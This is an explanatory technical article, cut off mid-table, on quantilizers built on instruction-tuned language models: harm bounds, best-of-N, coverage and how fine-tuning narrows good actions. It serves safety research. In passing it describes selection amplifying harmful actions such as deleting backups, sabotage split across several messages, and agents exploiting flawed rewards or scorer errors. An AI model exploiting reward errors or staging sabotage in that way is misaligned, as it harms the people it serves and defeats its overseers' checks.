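# Loss of good actions when a quantilizer samples from an instruction-tuned model

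## What a quantilizer does, and why an instruction-tuned model is offered as its base

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions when the stated goal leaves out some of what the designers care about. It draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions that a trusted source, the base distribution, would produce, whereas a maximizer takes whichever action scores highest on the goal. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", which MIRI announced in 2015 ahead of a 2016 AAAI workshop. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent assigned to make money on the stock market, which may well cause a market crash if it maximizes a utility function with no term for crashes.

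Taylor suggested a base made of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. A language model is the obvious modern stand-in, since anyone can sample from it repeatedly and count each whole response as one action. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, thinks building one from a language model should not be hard now, but expects it to perform too poorly to be worth using. Its performance depends on the base, because a quantilizer can only pick from actions the base makes likely.

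### A ten-action example

A quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest estimated utility and adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. It discards the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to one. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) specifies that an action straddling the cutoff keeps only the part of its probability that fits. Tied actions can be ranked in any order.

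Suppose the prompt is a request for a way to free disk space on a company server, and the utility estimate is the number of gigabytes freed. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Base probability | Estimated utility | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Remove duplicate files and old logs | 0.04 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.177 |
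| Compress the archives | 0.05 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.183 |
| Remove unused software | 0.20 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.422 |
| Clear the package cache | 0.20 | 50 | 0 | 0.137 |
| Clear temporary files | 0.15 | 40 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Empty the recycle bin | 0.15 | 30 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Shrink one log file | 0.10 | 20 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| Delete one old download | 0.06 | 10 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| Decline to help | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 |

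The first three responses have 0.10 of the base probability between them, which leaves room for another 0.10. The fourth has 0.20, so half of it gets in. Dividing by 0.2 gives the quantilizer's column. (The last column is for later.)

By the estimate, one draw from the base frees 42.8 gigabytes on average, the quantilizer frees 68.5, and a maximizer frees 100 by deleting the backups every time. If losing the backups counts as a harm of 100 on the same scale, and every other response as a harm of zero, then the base is worth 41.8 net of harm, the quantilizer 63.5 and the maximizer zero. If the harm is 1,000 instead, they are worth 32.8, 18.5 and minus 900, and sampling from the base without selection is best. So whether to quantilize, and how hard, depends on the expected harm of a draw from the base.

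### The harm bound and what it assumes

P(a) is the probability of an action a under the base, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The first step is to show that Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Q(a) equals P(a)/q for actions above the cut and is zero for actions below it. For the action on the cut, the quantilizer uses only as much base probability as it needs to bring the total from the actions above up to q. This action and those above it together hold at least q of the base probability, so the amount needed is at most P(a). Q(a) is that amount divided by q, so it is at most P(a)/q.

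The second step bounds expected harm. For any harm function c(a) that is never negative, we can multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q by c(a) and sum over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side becomes h/q, where h is the expected harm of one unselected draw from the base. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base's for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. In the server example, h is 1 and the quantilizer's expected harm is 5, exactly the limit, because the only harmful response is also the top-scoring one. If the harm had come from emptying the recycle bin instead, selection would have removed it entirely.

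This approach is attractive because it works without anyone having to write down c. The argument holds even for harms the designers never thought of, as long as the base seldom causes them.

Taylor also proved that no rule that keeps expected harm at or below h/q for every possible harm function gets more estimated utility than a quantilizer. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, and all the harm comes from that action, the rule's expected harm exceeds h/q. A rule that meets the bound for every harm function must therefore keep each action's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most estimated utility within that limit by raising the highest-ranked actions to it first and working down the ranking. The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* derives the same rule for an agent that trades off its score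 against the largest ratio between its own probabilities and the base's. An agent that trades off its score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of these ratios, instead multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score. Training with human feedback commonly uses the KL penalty, which sets no fixed limit on how much more likely any single action can become.

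The bound depends heavily on harm never being negative, which means the hidden part of the outcome can only make things worse. Carey drops this assumption. If ordinary actions carry hidden benefits of up to c, a quantilizer's selection may remove those benefits, and the guarantee weakens by a further c(1−q)/q. If hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee, and imitating the base is the only safe choice. If hidden losses are limited instead, either imitation or outright maximization has the better guarantee. According to MIRI, Taylor also cautions that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

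Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed reward functions, using 901 human demonstrations for a car between two hills, 3,835 for a hopping robot and 380 for video pinball. The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flawed rewards in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball. These quantilizers were small networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, which is quite different from sampling a language model, but the results still illustrate that the bound limits harm without guaranteeing usefulness.

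### Best-of-N as a practical version

Building an exact quantilizer requires finding the score that marks the top fraction q. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest estimating that score from samples and rejecting every response below it. They also suggest a simpler alternative, the widely used best-of-N method, which draws N responses and keeps the best.

Best-of-N can return a given response a only if a is among its N draws. Each draw from the base produces a with probability P(a), so the chance that a appears at least once is at most N times P(a). Best-of-N therefore makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the base, and its expected harm is at most N times h. With N = 1/q, this is the same harm guarantee that a q-quantilizer has.

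*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derived a closed form for the exact best-of-N probabilities. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use it to write the ratio of a response's best-of-N probability to its base probability as a sum of N terms, assuming that no two responses share a score. Each term is a product of probabilities and so at most 1, which again gives a ceiling of N. When every response is individually rare, the ratio is close to N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of base samples that score lower. For N = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top, 9.1 at the 99th percentile, 3.9 at the 90th and 0.02 at the median. For a 0.1-quantilizer, it would be 10 everywhere above the 90th percentile and zero below it. Best-of-10 has a less sharp cutoff and returns something from outside the top tenth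 about 35% of the time. In the server example, best-of-5 frees 65.3 gigabytes by the estimate, with a harm of 4.9, while the quantilizer frees 68.5, with a harm of 5.

Increasing N can reduce accuracy, even when compute is not a constraint. Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three language models and a separate model to score the answers. As N increased, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The choice of base therefore matters, because if good responses appear only at very large N, finding them requires values of N at which the scorer's mistakes often determine which response is chosen.

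### Why selection applies to whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could also quantilize each token. The harm guarantee would then no longer hold, because raising each token's probability by a factor of up to 1/q could make a complete response of T tokens up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base model.

If the base model gives each token of a 20-token harmful response a probability of one half, given the tokens before it, it writes the full response about once in a million samples. A rule that keeps only the half of the probability with the highest estimated utility at each token could write it every time, if those 20 tokens have the highest estimated utility. Selecting among whole responses at q = 0.5 at most doubles the response's probability.

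*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves the general version for control policies. If a new policy never takes any action more than α times as often as a safe base policy does, its probability of breaking a safety rule over T steps is at most the base policy's bound times α^T. The paper notes that this is very conservative for long episodes and eventually becomes vacuous for any α above 1. An α of 1.01 over 500 steps gives a factor of about 145. This growth matters because the reason to use a quantilizer is its worst-case guarantee, even though most text would come nowhere near the worst case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N, likewise sets token-by-token generation aside and treats each response as a single item.

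The same arithmetic applies when a model acts many times in a row. If harms add up across separate prompts, the total still grows by a factor of at most 1/q. But if a harm needs a particular combination of responses, such as one step of a sabotage in each of three messages, that combination can become (1/q)^3 times as likely. For an agent, it is therefore safe to select among entire transcripts rather than individual responses, but sampling many transcripts takes a lot of compute.

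### The case for an instruction-tuned base

Pretraining gives a language model its first distribution over text. At each position in a very large collection of documents, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Over enough text, the model comes to approximate how people write, including their errors, insults, scams and malware. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as a web page might.

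Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same objective on a much smaller and more selective set of instructions paired with example responses written by people or other models. Usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. The resulting instruction-tuned model has learned to produce the kind of response found in the examples. Many commercial assistants are also trained further on preferences or rewards, which changes the distribution again, for different reasons.

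A quantilizer needs a source of actions that its operator trusts, which is one reason to use the tuned model as the base. Developers can choose who writes the demonstrations and read a good share of them, which nobody can do for the pretraining text. SFT is in effect the imitation of trusted demonstrators that Taylor and Carey had in mind. The tuned model's typical responses are also less harmful, which lowers h, and the bound on expected harm is proportional to h. If fine-tuning cuts h tenfold, the operator can keep the same q and have a tenth of the worst-case harm, or divide q by ten and select much harder for the same worst case.

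There is little direct evidence. The closest is from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training models under a safety constraint. Its method draws ten responses from a safety-tuned model and picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for exceeding a safety limit. Over 90% of the results were safe, compared with 60% for an earlier method, safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback with a safety constraint). The guarantee holds only when at least one of the ten responses is safe. The paper's reason for assuming this is that the model's safety training "will likely cover the safe policies". That is plausible for safe responses, but it doesn't show that the model still produces useful ones. A model that declined every request would also do very well on this safety measure.

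One commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* would instead start from a model before any reinforcement learning, arguing that the guarantee holds only if the model correctly predicts the safe distribution. The commenter doesn't object to SFT, but the same worry applies to any training that moves a model away from predicting what trusted people would do.

### Strict and effective support

It is tempting to say that fine-tuning removes actions from the model. Strictly speaking it almost never does. The support of a distribution, in the definition that *Top-b* (2026) repeats, is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and softmax, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains, gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however small. Multiply those together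 and every finite response has a non-zero probability as well, before fine-tuning and after. (Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens are an exception, since they create exact zeros.)

So the strict support of a tuned model contains every good action and every harmful one, and it cannot be used to tell bases apart. Carey shows that a strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action to which the base gives zero probability. A softmax model gives every action nonzero probability, so this condition rules out no strategy.

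The operator needs effective support, meaning the set of actions likely enough to appear in the number of samples one can practically draw. A response with a probability of one in a million will appear in only about one in a thousand best-of-1,000 runs, so it is practically unavailable to anyone using that method.

A passage can easily fall out of effective support when a model generates it token by token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) has a lemma that shows why. Suppose a 50-token passage has a probability of at least one in a thousand. At most nine of its tokens can have a probability of one half or less, because ten would bring the passage's probability below one in a thousand. At least 41 tokens must therefore have a probability above one half, which makes each of them the model's top-ranked token at its step.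 If fine-tuning lowers the probability of three of the less likely tokens from 0.1 to 0.001 each, the passage becomes a million times less likely, although each token's probability falls only by a factor of 100.

For long responses the exact wording hardly matters, since any particular string of 300 tokens is usually improbable under any model. The relevant quantity is the good mass g, the total probability on a given prompt of all the ways to write the same good plan.

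Fine-tuning puts harmful actions out of reach in the same way, which is why the tuned model is attractive as a base. In the server example, suppose fine-tuning makes the top three responses, including the deletion of the backups, ten times rarer, and the lost probability goes to the duller responses below them. Base harm drops from 1 to 0.1. To get the two good responses back to their old frequency, the operator has to cut q from 0.2 to 0.02, which returns expected harm to exactly 5 and takes ten times as much sampling. The trouble comes when good and harmful actions become rarer at different rates. Suppose the two good responses become ten times rarer but the deletion only twice as rare. Base harm has halved, so the model looks safer on any test of its typical output. But at the q of 0.02 that brings the good responses back, the quantilizer deletes the backups a quarter of the time, and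 expected harm is 25, five times what it was with the untuned base.

A low h is therefore not enough to justify choosing a base. Anyone considering an instruction-tuned model has to find out whether, for the prompts that matter to them, it has lost good actions faster than harmful ones.

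## How much probability on good actions a given q needs

A fall in the good mass g can leave a quantilizer's chance of picking a good action unchanged or reduce it to nearly zero, depending on how g compares with q. Suppose for now that the utility estimate is accurate enough to rank every good action above every other action. The quantilizer then fills its fraction q of the base with good actions first. They fill all of that fraction if g is at least q and a share g/q of it otherwise, so the chance of picking a good action is min(1, g/q).

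With the same estimate, best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of its N samples is good. One sample is not good with probability 1 − g, and none of the N is good with probability (1 − g)^N, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − g)^N. If "good" means "correct", this is pass@k with k = N.

| Good mass g | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-100 | Samples for a 95% chance of a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
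| 0.02 | 1 | 0.87 | about 150 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.39 | about 600 |
| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 60,000 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a good action every time as long as g is at least 0.01, so fine-tuning could cut g from 0.2 to 0.02 without lowering its success rate. Below 0.01, its success rate falls in proportion to g, reaching 50% at g = 0.005. Best-of-100 has no such threshold, and it succeeds only 63% of the time when g is 0.01. When good actions are very rare, the two methods succeed about equally often, because 100 samples almost never contain more than one good action.

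An operator can always restore success by lowering q to g, but this raises the harm ceiling, h/q, and the number of samples by the same factor.

### Why averages over prompts mislead

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and averaging g over prompts before using them gives the wrong answer. In an invented example with two prompts, an even base has g = 0.3 on both, and an uneven base has g = 0.9 on one and 0.0001 on the other.

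| | Even base | Uneven base |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| pass@2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| pass@100 | almost 1 | 0.505 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |

On a benchmark that reports single-sample accuracy, the uneven base scores much higher. With two samples per prompt, the even base does slightly better, and with 100 it almost never fails, while the uneven base still fails about half the time. Probability on good actions beyond q on an easy prompt doesn't help the quantilizer, so it can't make up for a shortage on a hard one.

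This matters for any model whose training has concentrated probability on one favored answer per prompt. Its single-sample accuracy rises on prompts where the favored answer is right, which can easily mask the prompts where that answer is wrong and the right one has become very rare. An operator needs to know how g varies across prompts, especially how many prompts have g below the intended q.

### The same cost in bits

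Bits are a convenient unit because they add where probabilities multiply. Halving a set of candidates takes one bit of selection, so picking out actions with total probability g takes about log2(1/g) bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 provides 6.6 bits, which is enough for g = 0.02 (5.6 bits) but one bit short for g = 0.005 and 7.6 bits short for g = 0.00005. Each missing bit halves the chance of success. Fine-tuning that makes good actions ten times rarer raises the requirement by 3.3 bits.

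A quantilizer can also be seen as an ordinary optimizer that may output only a few bits, an equivalence stated in the title of a 2021 LessWrong post by the user itaibn0, "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output". In a fixed, numbered list of random samples from the base, about one sample in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so one of them almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 1/q places. Naming its place takes log2(1/q) bits and a few more, so an optimizer that can output that many bits can do as well as the quantilizer.

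Conversely, an optimizer limited to n bits chooses among 2^n outputs. If the base gives each of them equal probability, the best one has probability 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n has to pick it or another output that scores as well.

The equivalence is less damaging than it looks, even though people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that. The converse needs a base that gives every short output a fair share of probability, and a base built from human behavior does not. "Delete the backups" is a very short instruction, but a trusted administrator almost never gives it. With such a base, the bits measure how far an action is from ordinary behavior, whatever its length. In best-of-100, the selection itself contributes little, because the scorer only picks one of 100 outputs that the base has written.

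Gaining n bits of selection takes about 2^n samples. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post by Adam Jermyn, one objection is that quantilizing adds few bits for many samples, and so probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer. One reply was that the loss of performance is important, but that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the base is safe and the task needs little filtering. A base that has lost its good actions doesn't meet that last condition. At g = 0.00005, an operator who wants a 95% chance of a good response has to generate and score about 60,000 responses to a single prompt.

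### When the utility estimate is wrong

So far the scorer has made no mistakes. Real scorers do, and rare good actions make the mistakes more costly.

True and estimated utility are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε² is the average squared difference between them over samples from the base. Even when ε is small, the scorer can be badly wrong about rare actions, because they contribute little to the average. Suppose ε is 0.005. If the good actions have a total probability g of 0.00005, the scorer could be wrong by 0.71 on every one of them and perfect on everything else. If g is 0.02, the scorer can make the same error on every good action only if that error is at most 0.035.

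*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general limit. The paper compares a selection method with some better policy, the comparator, and uses a coverage coefficient C to measure how well the base covers the comparator. C is the average, over the comparator's responses, of each response's probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base. A large C means the comparator relies on responses the base seldom gives.

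If the comparator is the base restricted to its good actions, each good action is 1/g times as likely as under the base, where g is the base's probability of a good action. The coverage coefficient C is therefore 1/g. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no other policy that always acts well has a smaller C, so a tenfold drop in g raises this minimum tenfold.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the base allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the comparator by at least ¼·√(C·ε²) in true utility. With ε = 0.005, this bound is 0.009 for g = 0.02, 0.018 for g = 0.005 and 0.18 for g = 0.00005. More sampling cannot remove this shortfall, because the estimate lacks the information needed to tell good actions from bad. This is a worst case, and an actual scorer's errors may occur where they do little damage. ε is also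 specific to the base, so the operator has to measure it again after fine-tuning.

#### Why more samples can make best-of-N worse

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so it limits the scorer's expected squared error in the same way that it limits expected harm. The average squared error among the selected responses is at most N·ε², so the root-mean-square error is at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.005, this limit is 0.05 at N = 100 and 0.5 at N = 10,000.

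Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of best-of-N that is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk that the samples include nothing good, which falls roughly as C/N. The second is √N·ε, which grows without limit as N increases. They also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √N·ε, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. The operator needs an N large enough to find a good response but small enough to avoid finding many that the scorer overrates. A narrower base distribution requires a larger N, which also increases the √N·ε term.

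How well best-of-N can do with a carefully chosen N depends on the kind of utility. If actions are either good or not good, the probability of finding no good action falls exponentially, as e^(−gN), and an N of about (1/g)·ln(1/ε) comes close to the best possible result. For g = 0.005 and ε = 0.005, that is about 1,060 samples, although the theory leaves the constants open. With finer grades of utility, the best comparator may strongly favor a few responses. Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall of best-of-N can then be of order ε^(2/3) for any N, even though a shortfall of order ε is achievable. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

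Whether best-of-N is optimal also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that it is optimal, up to constant factors, when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons rather than to maximize average utility.

#### Selecting with a fixed ceiling

The trouble with best-of-N is that N sets both how widely the method searches and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism, which works by rejection sampling:

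1. Draw N responses from the base and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. The operator chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average one.
3. Go through the responses in turn and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first response accepted, or a fresh draw from the base if there is none.

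The resulting distribution maximizes estimated utility minus a penalty of β(C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the chosen policy itself. It resembles a quantilizer, except that the weight rises gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff. Suppose the base's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, and the weight rises from zero at the 80th percentile to 10 at the top. A 0.1-quantilizer's weight jumps from zero to 10 at the 90th percentile, so both have the same maximum weight and therefore the same harm ceiling.

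Extra samples only bring the algorithm closer to this fixed distribution. With β near ε/√C, its shortfall is of order √(C·ε²), which matches the limit that applies to every method. Similarly, a true quantilizer with a fixed q has a typical scoring error of at most ε/√q, however many samples the operator uses to locate the cutoff. This is a good reason to prefer a quantilizer to best-of-N with a growing N.

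Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per question from several small language models and scored them with four reward models of increasing size. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder math problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from the base, and best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, rejection sampling | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, rejection sampling |
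|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the weakest scorer, taking the best of 8,192 responses (best-of-N) was worse than taking one at random, but with the strongest it outperformed rejection sampling, the more cautious method. The comparison favors rejection sampling somewhat, because the researchers picked its best β and left N at 8,192. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong and a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in theory.

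*From Curiosity to Caution* found the same rise and fall with an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the OASST scorer. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The paper criticizes the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally. Its own method trains a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the score of any response where the prediction is poor. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy was 81.1% at N = 512. If the base has narrowed so much that good responses are rare, the penalty could fall on them too, because they are no longer typical.

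An operator who stays with best-of-N can at least use data to choose N. Schweisthal and colleagues propose estimating how much each candidate N improves on a single draw, then choosing the N with the highest lower confidence bound on that improvement. If the data support no improvement at any N, their rule returns N = 1, a single draw from the base.

### Coverage across many prompts

Averages hide the prompts that fail, so an operator with thousands of prompts needs a summary that counts those failures. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines one called the coverage profile. It compares the model with a target policy that responds well. The profile at N is the probability, for a random prompt and a response drawn from the target policy, that the response is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. A lower value means better coverage.

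If each prompt has exactly one good response and the target always gives it, the ratio is 1/g, so the profile at N is the share of prompts on which g is 1/N or less. At N = 100, the profile is zero for the even base above and one half for the uneven base. These values are very close to how often each base fails in 100 samples.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low profile is sufficient for best-of-N to succeed when the scorer is accurate, and that it is also necessary in the worst case. If the profile at M is at most one half, then with 2M·ln(1/δ) samples, best-of-N's success rate falls short of the target's by at most the profile plus δ. For M = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is about 600 samples. To prove necessity, they define the good responses as exactly those that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the target. On any prompt, the chance that N samples include a good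 response is then at most half the chance that a single draw from the target is good, so best-of-N's success rate falls short of the target's by at least half the profile at 2N.

#### Why cross-entropy is a poor substitute

Pretraining and SFT minimize cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training text. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio used in the coverage profile. The profile is how often that ratio passes N. Two models can have the same average but very different tails, and how well repeated sampling works depends on the tail.

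A low KL divergence guarantees a low profile, but only weakly. Guaranteeing a shortfall of δ this way takes around e^(KL/δ) samples. With a divergence of 2 for whole responses and a δ of 0.1, that is e^20, or nearly 500 million. Divergence also accumulates over the tokens of a response, so the guarantee weakens as responses get longer. However, when Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths of three different lengths through graphs, the divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the profile at N = 16 settled at about the same level for all three.

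In an extreme case, a rare outcome never occurs in the training data, and a model fitted to that data gives it zero probability. This makes the KL divergence infinite. But if the outcome's true probability is 1 in 10,000, the model misses only that fraction of cases, so the coverage profile barely changes.

#### A fine-tuning run that improved one measure and worsened the other

Chen and colleagues also built a task in which cross-entropy and coverage diverge during fine-tuning. They pretrained a small transformer on three kinds of graph, then fine-tuned it on two of them, mixed 90 to 10. Every graph had four valid paths from start to finish, and the demonstrations always showed one of them. In the common kind, a rule based on odd and even node numbers determined which one. In the rare kind, the opposite rule applied. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds apart, but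 extracting it was too hard for the model.

KL divergence fell throughout the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. The coverage profile improved at first, then worsened over roughly the second half, as fitting the common kind of graph better made the model fit the rare kind worse. At larger numbers of samples, the coverage profile predicted success clearly better than KL divergence did.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model assigns the same probabilities for both kinds of graph and puts all of its probability on the two demonstrated paths. If each path gets a probability of one half, cross-entropy is 0.69, and eight samples include the right path 99.6% of the time. If the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.1, matching the training mix, cross-entropy falls to 0.33 and single-sample accuracy rises from 50% to 82%. But the chance that eight samples include the right path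 falls to 95.7%, because the right path for the rare graphs is now a fifth as likely. The model is therefore a worse base for a quantilizer, even though it has improved by the usual measures.

In practice, validation loss should not be the only basis for choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this chose better checkpoints than minimum KL divergence did. The tournament needs only the candidates' probabilities, whereas the true profile requires those of the data source, which are usually unknown.

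The graph task is small and was designed to show the effect, so it is evidence that the conflict can occur, but not of how common it is in large models. The profile can also exaggerate a loss because it compares exact responses, and a model may assign a very low probability to a particular wording while still often giving the same answer in other words. Chen and colleagues therefore define a version that compares only final answers. Its value is never higher than the original's, and it is closer to what good mass measures.

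### KL-regularized training keeps the base's ratios

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains why training with a KL penalty, which builds selection into the model itself, generally doesn't undo the narrowing.

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each base probability by exp(utility/β) and rescales. Two actions with the same utility get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the base makes one good answer 1,000 times as likely as another of equal utility, so does this policy, for every value of β. A quantilizer also preserves the ratios among the probabilities of actions above its cutoff.

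Training can still raise the total probability of good actions. Suppose good actions score 1 and all others score 0. Raising the total probability of good actions from g to one half requires a β of about 0.26 when g is 0.02 and about 0.10 when g is 0.00005. Each good action becomes 1/(2g) times as likely, the same increase that a quantilizer with q = 2g gives. A harmful action wrongly scored 1 gets this increase too. Training therefore needs as much selection pressure as the quantilizer, and it leaves probability as unevenly spread among the good actions as before.

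A rare action can overtake a common one only by scoring higher, and the margin it needs is proportional to β. To become as likely as an action that started out 1,000 times as likely, it needs a score advantage of β·ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. At a typical β of 0.001, that is only about 0.007. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, at this β, a score gap of 0.1 between two answers that started out equally likely makes the better-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely. A penalty this weak therefore tends to put nearly all the probability on whichever response scores highest, even if it ranks first only because of a scoring error.

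To test the case of equal scores, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across many penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The formula predicts only that the trained model will keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2, training must have narrowed the model's outputs more than the objective required.

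Some papers nevertheless recommend the KL penalty as protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the policy can't collapse, because every action keeps a nonzero probability. This preserves strict support, but effective support can still collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more realistically attributes the pull towards a single outcome to maximizing expected reward. In its account, the penalty only opposes that pull, so developers have to tune the penalty's strength carefully.

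A narrow base also makes training harder. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the bound on the number of samples needed grows slightly faster than linearly with the base's coverage coefficient. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect judge by the judge's error and a coverage factor, which can grow without limit when the trained policy favors responses that are rare in the judge's calibration data. In experiments on control tasks, *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept the reference policy's average behavior fixed and reduced only its spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

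GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards to fix this. Their method takes the most probable good answer as an anchor and adds a bonus to the reward of every other good answer, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times rarer that answer is than the anchor under the base. All good answers are then equally likely under the best policy. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both about equally often. The bonus has a serious drawback for a quantilizer's operator, because it gives the largest increases to the rarest responses. The probability of a response 1,000 times rarer than the anchor rises 1,000-fold relative to the anchor's. If the scorer has mistaken a harmful response for a good one, that response's rarity under the base no longer makes it unlikely to be produced.

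## Why supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

Selection and KL-regularized training both keep the base distribution's probability ratios among equally good answers, so it matters how SFT sets those ratios. SFT's cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstrated response, not on whether another response would have been just as good.

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyze one training step in a simplified softmax model with one adjustable score per answer. The step raises the demonstrated answer's score by the learning rate times one minus that answer's probability, and lowers every other answer's score by the learning rate times its own probability. If four answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the demonstration shows the third, their scores change by −0.4, −0.3,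 +0.8 and −0.1 times the learning rate.

Li and colleagues object that this rule takes probability from sensible alternatives as well as from nonsense, so training on "I like coffee" makes "I like tea" less likely. They also object that it has no stopping point, because the demonstrated answer never reaches all of the probability and so can always gain more.

### Five good answers and one demonstration

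Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, five good and five bad, and the pretrained model gives each a probability of 0.1. The demonstration shows one of the good answers. With a learning rate of 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Training steps | Demonstrated answer | Each other good answer | All five good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 0.573 |
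| 5 | 0.755 | 0.027 | 0.864 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.0056 | 0.972 |
| 100 | 0.991 | 0.0010 | 0.995 |

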